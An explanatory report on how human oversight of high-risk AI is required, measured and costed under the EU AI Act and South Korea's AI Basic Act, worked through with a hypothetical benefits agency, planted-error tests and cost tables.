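Several of the deployer's other duties support oversight indirectly. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that should be registered in the EU database but isn't. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell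 those people that the system is being used. A claimant who knows that software was involved is more likely to question a strange refusal, and may spot an error that no handler would notice.

### How responsibility passes from provider to deployer

The provider knows how the system works but will not be present when the agency uses it. Article 14 therefore allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system or to identify measures for the deployer to carry out. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the instructions for use connect the provider's duties with the deployer's. The provider must include the information that overseers need, and the deployer must follow the instructions.

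At the benefits agency, this could happen as follows:

1. While testing the system, the software company finds that it misreads work histories with more than five employers.
2. The company builds in a flag for these claims and stops the system from refusing them automatically.
3. The instructions tell the agency to have a trained handler check each flagged claim against the original contracts, and to allow at least 20 minutes for it.
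4. The agency assigns enough handlers, trains them and monitors whether they keep up.
5. If handlers find that the system also misreads seasonal work, the agency reports this to the company, which changes the system or the instructions.

After step 3, the agency can no longer treat the check as optional. The Act doesn't generally require a human veto, but a provider can require one through the instructions for use. If the provider lists a person's approval of every refusal as an oversight measure, the deployer has to arrange it.

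The arrangement works badly if the instructions are vague. An instruction such as "Ensure appropriate human review" moves the burden to the agency without telling it anything useful. A provider may also ask for too much. If the instructions called for an experienced lawyer to review every claim, no agency could comply, but the provider could cite that requirement when something went wrong. The agency can best prevent both problems before it signs the contract. AESIA expects deployers to identify the legal requirements that affect their work and to run acceptance tests on the system. The agency could include the instructions in those tests by asking ordinary handlers to follow them for a week.

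A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the examples of an organisation putting its own name on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or creating an AI agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. Many organisations may not expect the last example to make them responsible. If an agency employee sets up a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims, no software company provides instructions about its limits, so the agency itself would have to design the oversight.

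### The draft European standard

Neither article specifies how to test a stop button or how quickly an overseer must be able to react. Technical standards should supply that detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

EN 18229-1 was originally going to cover human oversight, logging and transparency, but the standards committee has since split it into three parts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, limits Part 1 to logging. Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and human oversight has moved to Part 3. Guides from before the split, including AESIA's and VDE's, still refer readers to Part 1.

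Germany's standards body published the draft of Part 3 in August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It divides oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review: people examine outputs afterwards.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the system or a monitoring tool calls someone in.
- Continuous monitoring: someone watches the system as it runs.

The draft has no separate category for approval of every output. The closest equivalent is its rules for the two-person check on remote biometric matches, which cover technical means of blocking unreviewed matches and ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

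The draft is more specific than Article 14. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. It covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. It also addresses the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention isn't technically feasible. Finally, it sets conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and limits on the remaining risk, which could stop providers from relying on the instructions to deal with every problem.

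The public comment period in Germany ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Until the bodies adopt a final version and the EU publishes a reference to it, following the draft gives a provider no presumption of compliance. Even then, the courts would ultimately decide whether a system's oversight is effective. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that separate guidelines will cover the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers.

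Deployers may get less help from the standard than providers. The logging draft, for example, mainly addresses organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It includes events that providers should log so that deployers can monitor the system, but a standard for software companies is unlikely to specify how many case handlers an agency needs. There is also an international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), but following it would not in itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

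### South Korea's duty to supervise

The oversight duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's takes effect. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in recruitment and loan screening. Companies that provide such AI must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also carry out plans for managing risks and explaining the AI's results, take measures to protect users, and keep records of all this for five years, according to law firm Shin & Kim's note *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

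Unlike Article 26, Korea's rules require companies to publish the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system, on their premises or their website. A rejected loan applicant can therefore find out whom to call, though this helps only if that person has real power over the system.

The larger difference is who has duties at all. The Korean act covers those who develop AI and those who offer products or services that use it, but not "users", who only receive them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that campaigners objected because the government's draft decree treated organisations that use AI in their own work as "users". On that reading, the software company would have to arrange supervision of the benefits system, while the agency that employs the case handlers and sets their workload might have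 no duty under the act. The EU's split between provider and deployer is more complicated but seems clearly better here, because a software company can't give an agency's staff more time.

Under South Korea's act, a company that breaches the supervision duty can receive a corrective order. But the government has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The EU therefore has little Korean enforcement experience to learn from so far.

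### What an overseer needs

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 read like a list of sensible ideas with no theory behind them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues supply one. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work, or an objection that everyone ignores, gives only the appearance of power.
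- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander, lacks this.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could satisfy every other condition and use the position to do harm.

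Sterz and colleagues summarise effective human oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, because someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. On this view, a handler who can't see the claimant's documents lacks epistemic access, so they aren't morally responsible for the errors they miss.

The conditions match the legal duties fairly well, with one exception:

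| Condition | At the benefits agency | Closest legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A handler's correction changes the payment | Ability to override and stop; authority |
| Epistemic access | The handler can tell that a refusal is wrong, and why | Ability to understand limits and interpret outputs; competence and training |
| Self-control | The handler is alert and can act on independent judgement | Awareness of automation bias; ability to override; support |
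| Fitting intentions | The handler cares more about right decisions than about clearing the queue | No direct equivalent |

Sterz and colleagues don't link support to self-control themselves, but it belongs there if support includes a workload that leaves people able to concentrate.

The comparison also shows a gap in the provider's duties. Article 14 covers the interpretation of outputs but doesn't mention inputs. Many errors in benefit decisions probably start with incorrect inputs, such as an old address or an employer's mistaken tax return. A handler who sees only a clear, well-explained refusal can't tell that the system used the wrong data.

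Intentions are harder to regulate, because a law can't order people to care and the threat of a fine mostly affects the organisation. But employers shape what their staff try to achieve. If the agency rewards handlers for closing 80 claims a day, a handler who stops to investigate one loses out. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager has to pick the candidates who look strongest and also correct the system's unfairness towards others. Reporting rules can also create bad incentives. If handlers must write a report after every override but not after an acceptance, some will accept outputs they doubt.

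Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, groups the requirements in a way that handles this better. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, Fink's 2026 commentary on Article 14 sorts them by the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. Authority corresponds roughly to causal power, and comprehension to epistemic access. Workload, targets and reporting rules fit under environment. Environment is the more practical category for a legislator, because an inspector can ask to see an agency's performance targets but can't examine a handler's intentions.

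Fink also doubts that people are very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, and thinks they are better at listening to the individuals affected. If that holds for case handlers, the agency might protect claimants better by moving some handlers from reviewing outputs to answering the telephone. Fink warns against relaxing other safeguards just because a human is in the loop. According to Griesel and Matschak, the expert group behind the Commission's early AI policy took a compatible view and wanted more extensive testing where people could exercise less oversight.

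### Who watches what at the benefits agency

The conditions so far describe a single overseer, but no one person could oversee a million claims a year. The framework by Gaube and colleagues divides the work among real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In each layer, overseers repeat the same steps. They monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see whether the intervention helped.

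The agency could, for example, apply it as follows. The frequencies are invented, and neither the Act nor the framework prescribes them.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Case handlers | Claims that the system flags as doubtful, with the original documents | Before each flagged decision takes effect | Phone the claimant, replace the decision, report a pattern |
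| Systemic | An analyst at the agency and engineers at the software company | Refusal rates by group, overrides, successful appeals and a random sample of unflagged claims | Rates daily, the sample monthly | Send more claims to handlers, restrict the system to simpler claims, retrain it or stop it |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Complaints, logs, training records and handlers' workloads | Quarterly, and after every serious incident | Demand retraining or more staff, have the system suspended, notify the authority |

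An example shows why the agency needs more than case handlers. Suppose a fifth of claimants work part-time, and the system normally refuses 20% of them. After a software update, it refuses 26%. A handler who saw 80 random claims a day would see about 16 from part-time workers. About three of these would be refused before the update and about four after it, a change nobody would notice. The analyst sees refusals among all 800 part-time claims that day rise from about 160 to about 208. Chance would usually move that figure by only about 11 either way, so the increase stands out on the first day. The handler would need 50 working days to see as many part-time claims.

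The analyst still doesn't know whether the refusals are wrong. A supermarket chain may have closed, for example, and its former part-time staff may not meet the minimum period of employment. So the analyst sends 100 of the refused claims to experienced handlers, who find that the system now counts two part-time jobs as one. Fixing this takes several parties, because none of them can do the others' part. The analyst switches off automatic refusals for part-time workers, the software company corrects the update, and the compliance officer makes sure that the agency reopens the earlier refusals and informs the authority if the law requires it.

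Gaube and colleagues list the conditions for such a chain to work. Overseers must have the right information, be able to notice the relevant signals in it, and interpret them correctly. They must also be able to act and have a feasible intervention available. The agency's chain would have failed at the first step if the system had not recorded working hours, or at the last if the only available intervention had been to stop all 4,000 decisions a day.

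When the work is divided, people may assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed this risk between two officially designated overseers. At the agency, handlers could let a doubtful refusal pass because they expect the analyst to catch it, while the analyst relies on handlers to report anything odd. The agency can reduce this risk by writing down who must act on which signal. For example, a written rule could require the analyst to respond within two days to any pattern that three handlers have reported.

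The Act's duties cover all three layers, but unevenly. Article 14 gives the most detail on overseers who deal with a particular output, while systemic oversight rests mainly on the more general duties to enable and carry out monitoring. Yet systemic oversight may be the only kind that makes sense for some systems. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* gives the example of AI that decides on employees' pay rises, where overseers would check only that the overall results stayed within a set level of parity, without analysing individual decisions. Gaube and colleagues expect real-time oversight to be infeasible for some systems made up of many interacting AI agents. If the agency's software one day consults employers' and banks' own agents before it decides a claim, a case handler won't be able to follow the exchange as it happens, and most of the oversight will fall to the analyst.

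## Can regulators check that oversight works?

An inspector can easily check that the benefits agency has named and trained its overseers, kept its logs and installed a working stop button. But the law aims to reduce wrong decisions and harm, and these checks don't show whether it does.

Confirming that a system has human reviewers does not show that they review its decisions properly. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued a debt notice when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume.

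*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. This is much better than checking only whether a reviewer exists, but a reviewer could have all five and still miss most errors.

### What checklists and trials miss

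Published compliance tools rely heavily on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's duties with ways to verify them, has the assessor confirm that an operator can take control at any time and that the system records its actions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes more probing questions, such as which design choices reduce automation bias and whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside predefined exceptional cases. A company could answer all of these questions well even if its recruiters accept every ranking.

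A longer checklist doesn't solve the problem. Langer and colleagues point out that the possible items are endless, since an auditor could ask about the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift and much else, in any amount of detail. It's also unclear how often the auditor should repeat the audit. Without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

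Trials measure what overseers catch, but even a change of personnel may require a new trial. One trial often isn't enough to show which explanations or screen designs help, and Langer and colleagues think regulators may need reviews that pool many studies.

They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a trial when a checklist gives no clear result. That would miss some of the worst cases. An agency like the one behind Robodebt might well have clearly passed a checklist and so avoided a trial. It seems safer to choose some organisations for trials at random and others because their errors could do great harm.

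### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They examine what would happen if an authority tried to enforce it and find problems at every step.

The duty to address automation bias falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but psychologists also link the bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty and the social environment, which depend largely on the deployer. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could read it together with Article 14 and extend the duty to deployers as far as they control the causes.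 Until a court does so, an agency that gives its handlers five minutes per claim can argue that automation bias is the software company's responsibility.

It's also unclear what a provider has to do about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to check whether the warning worked. They think proof that the bias occurred could be evidence of a breach.

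A single decision can't prove that a reviewer was biased towards the AI's output. If a handler at the benefits agency confirms a wrong refusal, they may have deferred to the system, but they may also have misread a payslip or reached the same wrong conclusion independently. In the knee study, clinicians working without AI misread 23% of the scans that the AI got wrong. To establish bias, an authority would need many decisions, or an experiment that re-enacts the review, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too slow and expensive.

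They conclude that authorities will have to rely on expert witnesses. A psychologist could examine, for example, what the agency told its handlers about automation bias, or whether the time stamps suggest the handlers had stopped paying attention. This makes good records essential. A case may also depend on whose psychologist the court finds more credible, since the EU's Court of Justice does little fact-finding of its own.

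Enforcing this duty too eagerly could do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design their systems to make overseers reject too many outputs, because the Act mentions only the opposite mistake of accepting too many. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, handlers already overrode the system too often.

### When nobody agrees on the correct answer

An inspector can count errors only if someone can say which outputs were wrong. For a benefit claim this is usually possible, because the law sets an income limit and a payslip shows the income. It may not be possible to say whether an output was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring example from the signal detection paper by Langer, Baum and Schlicker.

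The provider of a hiring system states that it selects applicants from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. An employer has ten female and ten male applicants, and the system invites three women and four men:

- The selection rate is 3/10 = 30% for women and 4/10 = 40% for men.
- The ratio is 30/40 = 75%, which is below the 80% threshold.

The shortlist is unfair by the provider's own measure, but that measure isn't binding, and the overseer may read the applications and find the shortlist reasonable. The overseer has to protect the applicants' fundamental rights, so the relevant standard is EU non-discrimination law, which judges have applied with more attention to context than to statistics. If the overseer lets the shortlist stand, an inspector can't tell whether this was sound judgement or automation bias.

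The sample is also too small to show much. Seven invitations can't be divided equally between ten women and ten men, and the closest split, four to three, still puts one sex below the threshold. If the system had invited 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But the inspector still wouldn't know whether the difference was unlawful, since one group might have more relevant experience.

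Checking that oversight works is even harder in courts. Laux and Ruschemeier note that no correct verdict exists independently of the legal procedure, and that a verdict can be checked only through another procedure, such as an appeal.

### What standards could add

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with the evidence on its causes and remedies. They think testing each oversight arrangement empirically could be the gold standard, but doubt that legislators and standards bodies will require this for every high-risk system. As a less demanding alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

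Standards bodies have since moved some way in this direction. The draft DIN published covers testing for automation bias. If the EU references the final version, an annex will show which clause covers which requirement of the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An inspector could then see what following the standard is supposed to achieve.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Research hasn't settled whether training, confidence scores and some other obvious remedies work, so a company required to follow the research may not know what to do. Standards also apply mainly to providers, who don't set the handlers' workload.

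### A test with planted errors

Where correct answers exist, an agency can measure oversight directly by planting errors, as in the "forced error" mode described earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI companies delegate research to AI agents, cites two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto baggage screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

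The airport method is also common in Europe. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The EDPS suggests using similar techniques to keep people who oversee automated decisions alert.

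If handlers at the benefits agency review every claim, a test could work as follows. The results are invented and match the rates in the earlier example.

1. Experienced staff collect 400 old claims that the system decided wrongly, for instance refusals that claimants overturned on appeal. They change the names and dates but keep the wrong decisions.
2. Over 20 working days, the agency adds 20 of these claims a day to the usual 4,000. Each of the 50 handlers receives about eight in total. No real claimant is waiting for the result.
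3. The handlers correct 240 of the 400 errors. Their detection rate is therefore 60%, with a margin of about 5 percentage points either way.
4. The agency also takes 5,000 real claims from the same period. Handlers overrode the system on 207 of them. Two experts decide each of these again from the original documents, without knowing which answer was the system's. They find that the handler was right 60 times and wrong 147 times.
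5. If handlers catch 60% of errors, the 60 they corrected imply that the system made about 100 errors in the 5,000 claims. The other 4,900 decisions were correct, and handlers spoiled 147 of those, which gives a wrong override rate of 3%.

The handlers corrected 60 decisions but made 147 worse, although their detection rate alone would look respectable. The test also saves work, because the experts read 207 files instead of 5,000.

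The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error on the detection rate would be about 10 percentage points. Measuring the rate of wrong overrides takes even more cases because they are rare. Among 100 correct decisions, a rate of 3% produces three wrong overrides on average and a rate of 1% produces one, a difference that could easily be luck. The real margins would be somewhat wider because some handlers are much better than others.

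The agency should not use this test to judge individuals either. About one in six handlers who normally catch 60% of errors would, by bad luck, catch three or fewer of the eight planted in their work. Research on airport screeners suggests that a fairly reliable score for one person takes about 100 planted images, which must be hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth. For 50 handlers, that would mean 5,000 planted claims. The screeners' scores did predict how well they performed when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, which is encouraging for the method itself.

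The detection rate depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. An agency that plants only glaring errors could therefore report a misleadingly high detection rate. Old appeals are a less misleading source of test cases, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed, which are probably the easier ones.

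Overall, the experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had overridden every rating they disagreed with, their review would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. But they often recognised a bad AI rating without changing their own rating, which may already have been right. The agency should count corrected decisions, since a handler who doubts a refusal but still approves it doesn't help the claimant.

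Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect real problems, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Reviewers may also recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted X-ray images and found that 34% of such images contained visible artefacts or unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of weapons. At the agency, reviewers might recognise a planted case because it names an employer that closed two years ago.

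Planting errors also makes them more common, and people are better at finding things they see often. Airports plant images partly for this reason, but in a one-off inspection this effect makes handlers seem better at catching errors than they normally are. Twenty planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong decisions at the agency only from 2% to about 2.5%, but hundreds a day could make handlers so suspicious that they start to override correct decisions on real claims.

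### Liability instead of inspection

Legislators could also leave the checking to companies and make them pay when oversight fails. A company that pays for every wrong decision has a reason to find out whether its reviewers catch errors. It would also have a reason to find out how often reviewers wrongly override the system, which the duty on automation bias does not cover.

The EU has only partly made it easier to prove claims involving AI. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased proof in such claims. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that this leaves the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in certain cases, including where technical complexity makes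 proof excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

These rules could help a patient whose smart insulin pump gives the wrong dose, but they do little for the benefits agency's claimants. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, and it is aimed at manufacturers rather than organisations that use their products. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit would still have to appeal or sue the agency under national law.

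Bauer considers a contractual substitute, in which the provider promises to pay if its human backup fails. Because failures are hard to prove, the promised payment has to exceed the loss. If a client can prove only half of the failures, the payment for a €100,000 loss has to be €200,000. But courts in some countries won't enforce payments far above the actual loss, and the provider may not have the money. Bauer also argues that a regulator can verify an overseer's ability no better than a client can, which seems too pessimistic where either can arrange a test with planted errors. Bauer founded and runs a compliance advisory firm, and so has a business interest in the subject. The model's parameters are calibrated rather than estimated from data.

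More basically, liability only works if somebody notices the harm and sues. A person who wrongly loses €300 rarely sues, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that the system made a mistake. Small errors that affect thousands of people are what systemic oversight should catch, yet they are among the least likely to reach a court.

### Which breaches an authority could prove

The same authority may find one kind of rule easy to enforce and another nearly impossible:

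| Rule | What would prove a breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | One forbidden system in operation | Finding it and showing that it meets the definition |
| Strict human veto | One output that took effect without approval | Getting access to the logs or submitting a dummy case |
| Rule against decisions based "solely" on automation | Evidence that the reviewer had no real part in the decision | A careless approval can leave the same record as a careful one |
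| Duty to appoint and train overseers and keep logs | A missing person, record or log | Complete records don't show that oversight works |
| Duty to make oversight effective | Test results, or expert testimony on working conditions | The AI Act sets no minimum detection rate |

To enforce a ban, a regulator needs only one clear example of a violation and doesn't have to measure how accurate the system is or how attentive its users are. Disputes will mostly concern definitions. Langer and colleagues ask, for instance, whether software that detects fatigue would still be legal if the fatigue were a symptom of depression. Once a court has answered that hard question, the answer applies to every similar product, whereas regulators have to measure the effectiveness of oversight separately at each organisation.

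A strict veto is about as easy to enforce as a prohibition if the authority only checks whether someone approved the output. But Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside whether that person really made the decision. They also argue that meeting the AI Act's oversight duties doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. After the SCHUFA ruling, a decision may still count as automated if it depends decisively on the system's output.

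Regulators can use logs to detect a sham review more easily than to confirm a real one. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each medical claim, which is too little time for anyone to assess one. But a log showing that a file was open for five minutes proves little about whether the review was real. Agreement rates are as ambiguous as override rates. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they judged independently.

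An authority that suspects human review is a sham could plant test cases that no attentive reviewer would approve. At the benefits agency, these might be refusals for excessive income where the attached payslip plainly shows an income below the limit. If handlers approved 45 out of 50 such refusals, the agency would struggle to argue that they take a real part in its decisions, even if they had kept each file open for a long time.

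## What each option costs

A rule that is easy to enforce may still cost more than it's worth. Prohibiting an AI system means losing any savings or improvements it would have brought. A human veto takes staff time on every decision, so its cost grows with the number of cases. Organisational requirements bring costs for design, documentation, training and monitoring, but these are mostly fixed and rise much less as a system handles more cases.

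### The benefits agency's bill

Suppose an hour of a case handler's time costs the agency €50, and each handler works 1,500 hours a year after leave, sickness and training. Deciding a claim without AI takes 30 minutes, and checking an AI decision takes 6. All of these figures are assumptions. For one million claims a year, they give:

| Rule | Claims handlers read | Hours | Handlers | Labour cost |
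|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban: handlers decide every claim | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 333 | €25 million |
| Strict veto: handlers approve every AI decision | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 67 | €5 million |
| Organisational requirements: handlers check a 5% sample | 50,000 | 5,000 | 3 | €250,000 |

The ban costs the agency €20 million a year more than the veto, minus what it would have paid for the software. The ban could increase or reduce errors. If unaided handlers got 4% of claims wrong and the AI 2%, the ban would add 20,000 wrong decisions a year. If the handlers got 1% wrong, it would prevent 10,000 errors a year, at a cost of about €2,500 each compared with letting the system decide alone.

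Checking a random 5% of claims is cheap, but it can't stop most individual errors. The AI makes 20,000 errors a year, and the sample contains about 1,000 of them. If handlers catch 60% of those, they correct 600 and the other 19,400 stand. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that AI systems often produce too many outputs for people to evaluate each one, so oversight has to rely on samples, which tend to miss rare errors. A fault that affects 20 claims a year has a 36% chance of not appearing in the agency's sample.

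Sampling is more valuable against errors that repeat. In the earlier example, a faulty update led the system to refuse 48 more part-time workers a day. Stopping such a fault 50 working days sooner would prevent 2,400 wrong refusals. The agency would also need an analyst and a compliance officer, bringing the total cost to €400,000 at the same hourly rate. If these measures stopped one such fault a year, each refusal prevented would cost about €167.

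### When reviewing everything pays

Full review costs the agency both the handlers' time and the correct decisions they spoil. With the earlier rates (the AI gets 2% wrong, handlers catch 60% of those errors and wrongly override 3% of correct decisions), handlers would correct 12,000 errors a year and introduce 29,400. Suppose each wrong override costs €100. The calculation is then:

- Labour: €5,000,000
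- Wrong overrides: 29,400 × €100 = €2,940,000
- Cost per corrected error: €7,940,000 / 12,000 = about €662

Full review is therefore worth its cost only if the average AI error costs more than about €662, counting the claimant's losses as well as the agency's. A family that misses its rent after a wrong refusal could easily lose more than that, but a €40 overpayment is far less.

More generally, if *c* is the cost of reviewing one claim and *w* the cost of a wrong override, review pays when an AI error costs more than:

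(*c* + *f*(1 − *e*) · *w*) / (*h* · *e*)

Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumption changed | An AI error must cost more than |
|---|---|
| None | €662 |
| A review takes 3 minutes | €453 |
| A review takes 12 minutes | €1,078 |
| The AI gets 10% of claims wrong | €128 |
| The AI gets 0.5% of claims wrong | €2,662 |
| Handlers wrongly override only 0.25% of correct decisions | €437 |
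| A wrong override costs €500 | €1,642 |
| Handlers review only the doubtful tenth of claims, for 30 minutes each | €384 |

The last row uses the earlier assumption that the doubtful tenth contains 60% of the errors.

The AI's error rate matters most here. At 2%, handlers read 83 claims for every error they correct, and at 0.5% they read 333. A veto that was worthwhile when a legislature adopted it can therefore stop being so as the software improves, unless the remaining errors are much more harmful.

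The 3-minute row is probably too optimistic, since hurried handlers are likely to miss more errors. If their detection rate fell to 30%, the threshold would rise to €907, so halving the time would make each corrected error more expensive. The calculation also leaves out the value of having an accountable person behind each decision. A legislature could reasonably decide that this accountability is worth €5 a claim.

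For a small organisation, a human veto can be cheaper than organisational requirements. A town office with 10,000 claims a year would pay €50,000 to have staff approve every AI decision, but €152,500 for the analyst, the compliance officer and checks on a 5% sample. On these figures, organisational requirements become cheaper above about 32,000 claims a year. Smaller offices could lower that threshold by sharing staff.

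### What the Commission expected oversight to cost

The official estimates date from 2021, when the European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act. It took its cost figures from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which it had commissioned from outside researchers. The study assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, and estimated what five groups of requirements would cost each year:

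| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The cost estimate for human oversight consists of a tenth of a data scientist's time (€6,400), additional software (€500) and 27 hours of other work (€864). The study says providers and users will need "extensive staff training", but budgets only eight hours for it. It also calls the estimate very uncertain, because nobody knew what kind of oversight the law would require.

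On the agency's assumptions, a tenth of a full-time worker is 150 hours a year, enough to approve 1,500 claims. The agency receives that many in a morning. The study mentions human approval of rejected social security applications as one possible form of oversight, but €7,764 is too little to pay for that on a large scale. It is roughly the cost of monitoring a system. Having a person approve every claim at the agency would cost more than 600 times as much.

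The impact assessment treats human oversight as an operating cost for the organisation using the system, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, "if at all". For suppliers, it counts only the requirements on data, documentation and information, leaving out robustness and accuracy because a competent company would test these anyway. The estimated cost to suppliers is about €10,000 per system, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting other work that companies would do without the law.

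The Commission then scaled this up, estimating that suppliers' costs would be 4–5% of AI investment. That investment could reach €65 billion in 2025, so regulating all AI would cost about €3 billion. The Commission assumed that only 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, and put the cost of regulating those at €100 million to €500 million. Legislators hadn't yet settled the list of high-risk uses, so the Commission based the 5 to 15% on its reasoning that a category meant for exceptional cases should be small.

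The totals exclude human oversight, according to a note under the table. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) repeats the €100 million to €500 million for organisations that "develop or use" high-risk AI, without mentioning the exclusion. At €170,000 a system, €65 billion buys about 382,000 systems. If 5 to 15% of them are high-risk and each has one user, oversight at €7,764 per user would add €148 million to €445 million, roughly doubling the total. A system with 100 users would incur the oversight cost 100 times.

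Neither document appears to estimate what the prohibitions would cost. A UK government evidence report criticises the supporting study for counting only compliance costs and leaving out the effect of prohibited systems.

### Why other estimates are so much higher

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. That is at least 20 times the Commission's figure, although both used the same study.

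Most of the gap comes from applying the full 17% rate to all AI investment. The study's €29,277 is 17% of the value of a €170,000 system, and 17% of €65 billion is about €11 billion, which is close to the Center's result. CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the study, objected to this use of its number. The main costs apply only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10% of the total, and the full 17% applies only to companies that do not already meet any of the requirements.

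That seems right, though the Center had a point about scope. It argued that the Act would label more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors as high-risk. The share of a sector's systems that count as high-risk can be much smaller, since a hospital's AI for ordering bandages isn't a medical device. Even if a third of all AI investment were high-risk, the Commission's method would give an estimate of only about €1 billion. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, said the debate depends on this share. The cost per system matters almost as much.

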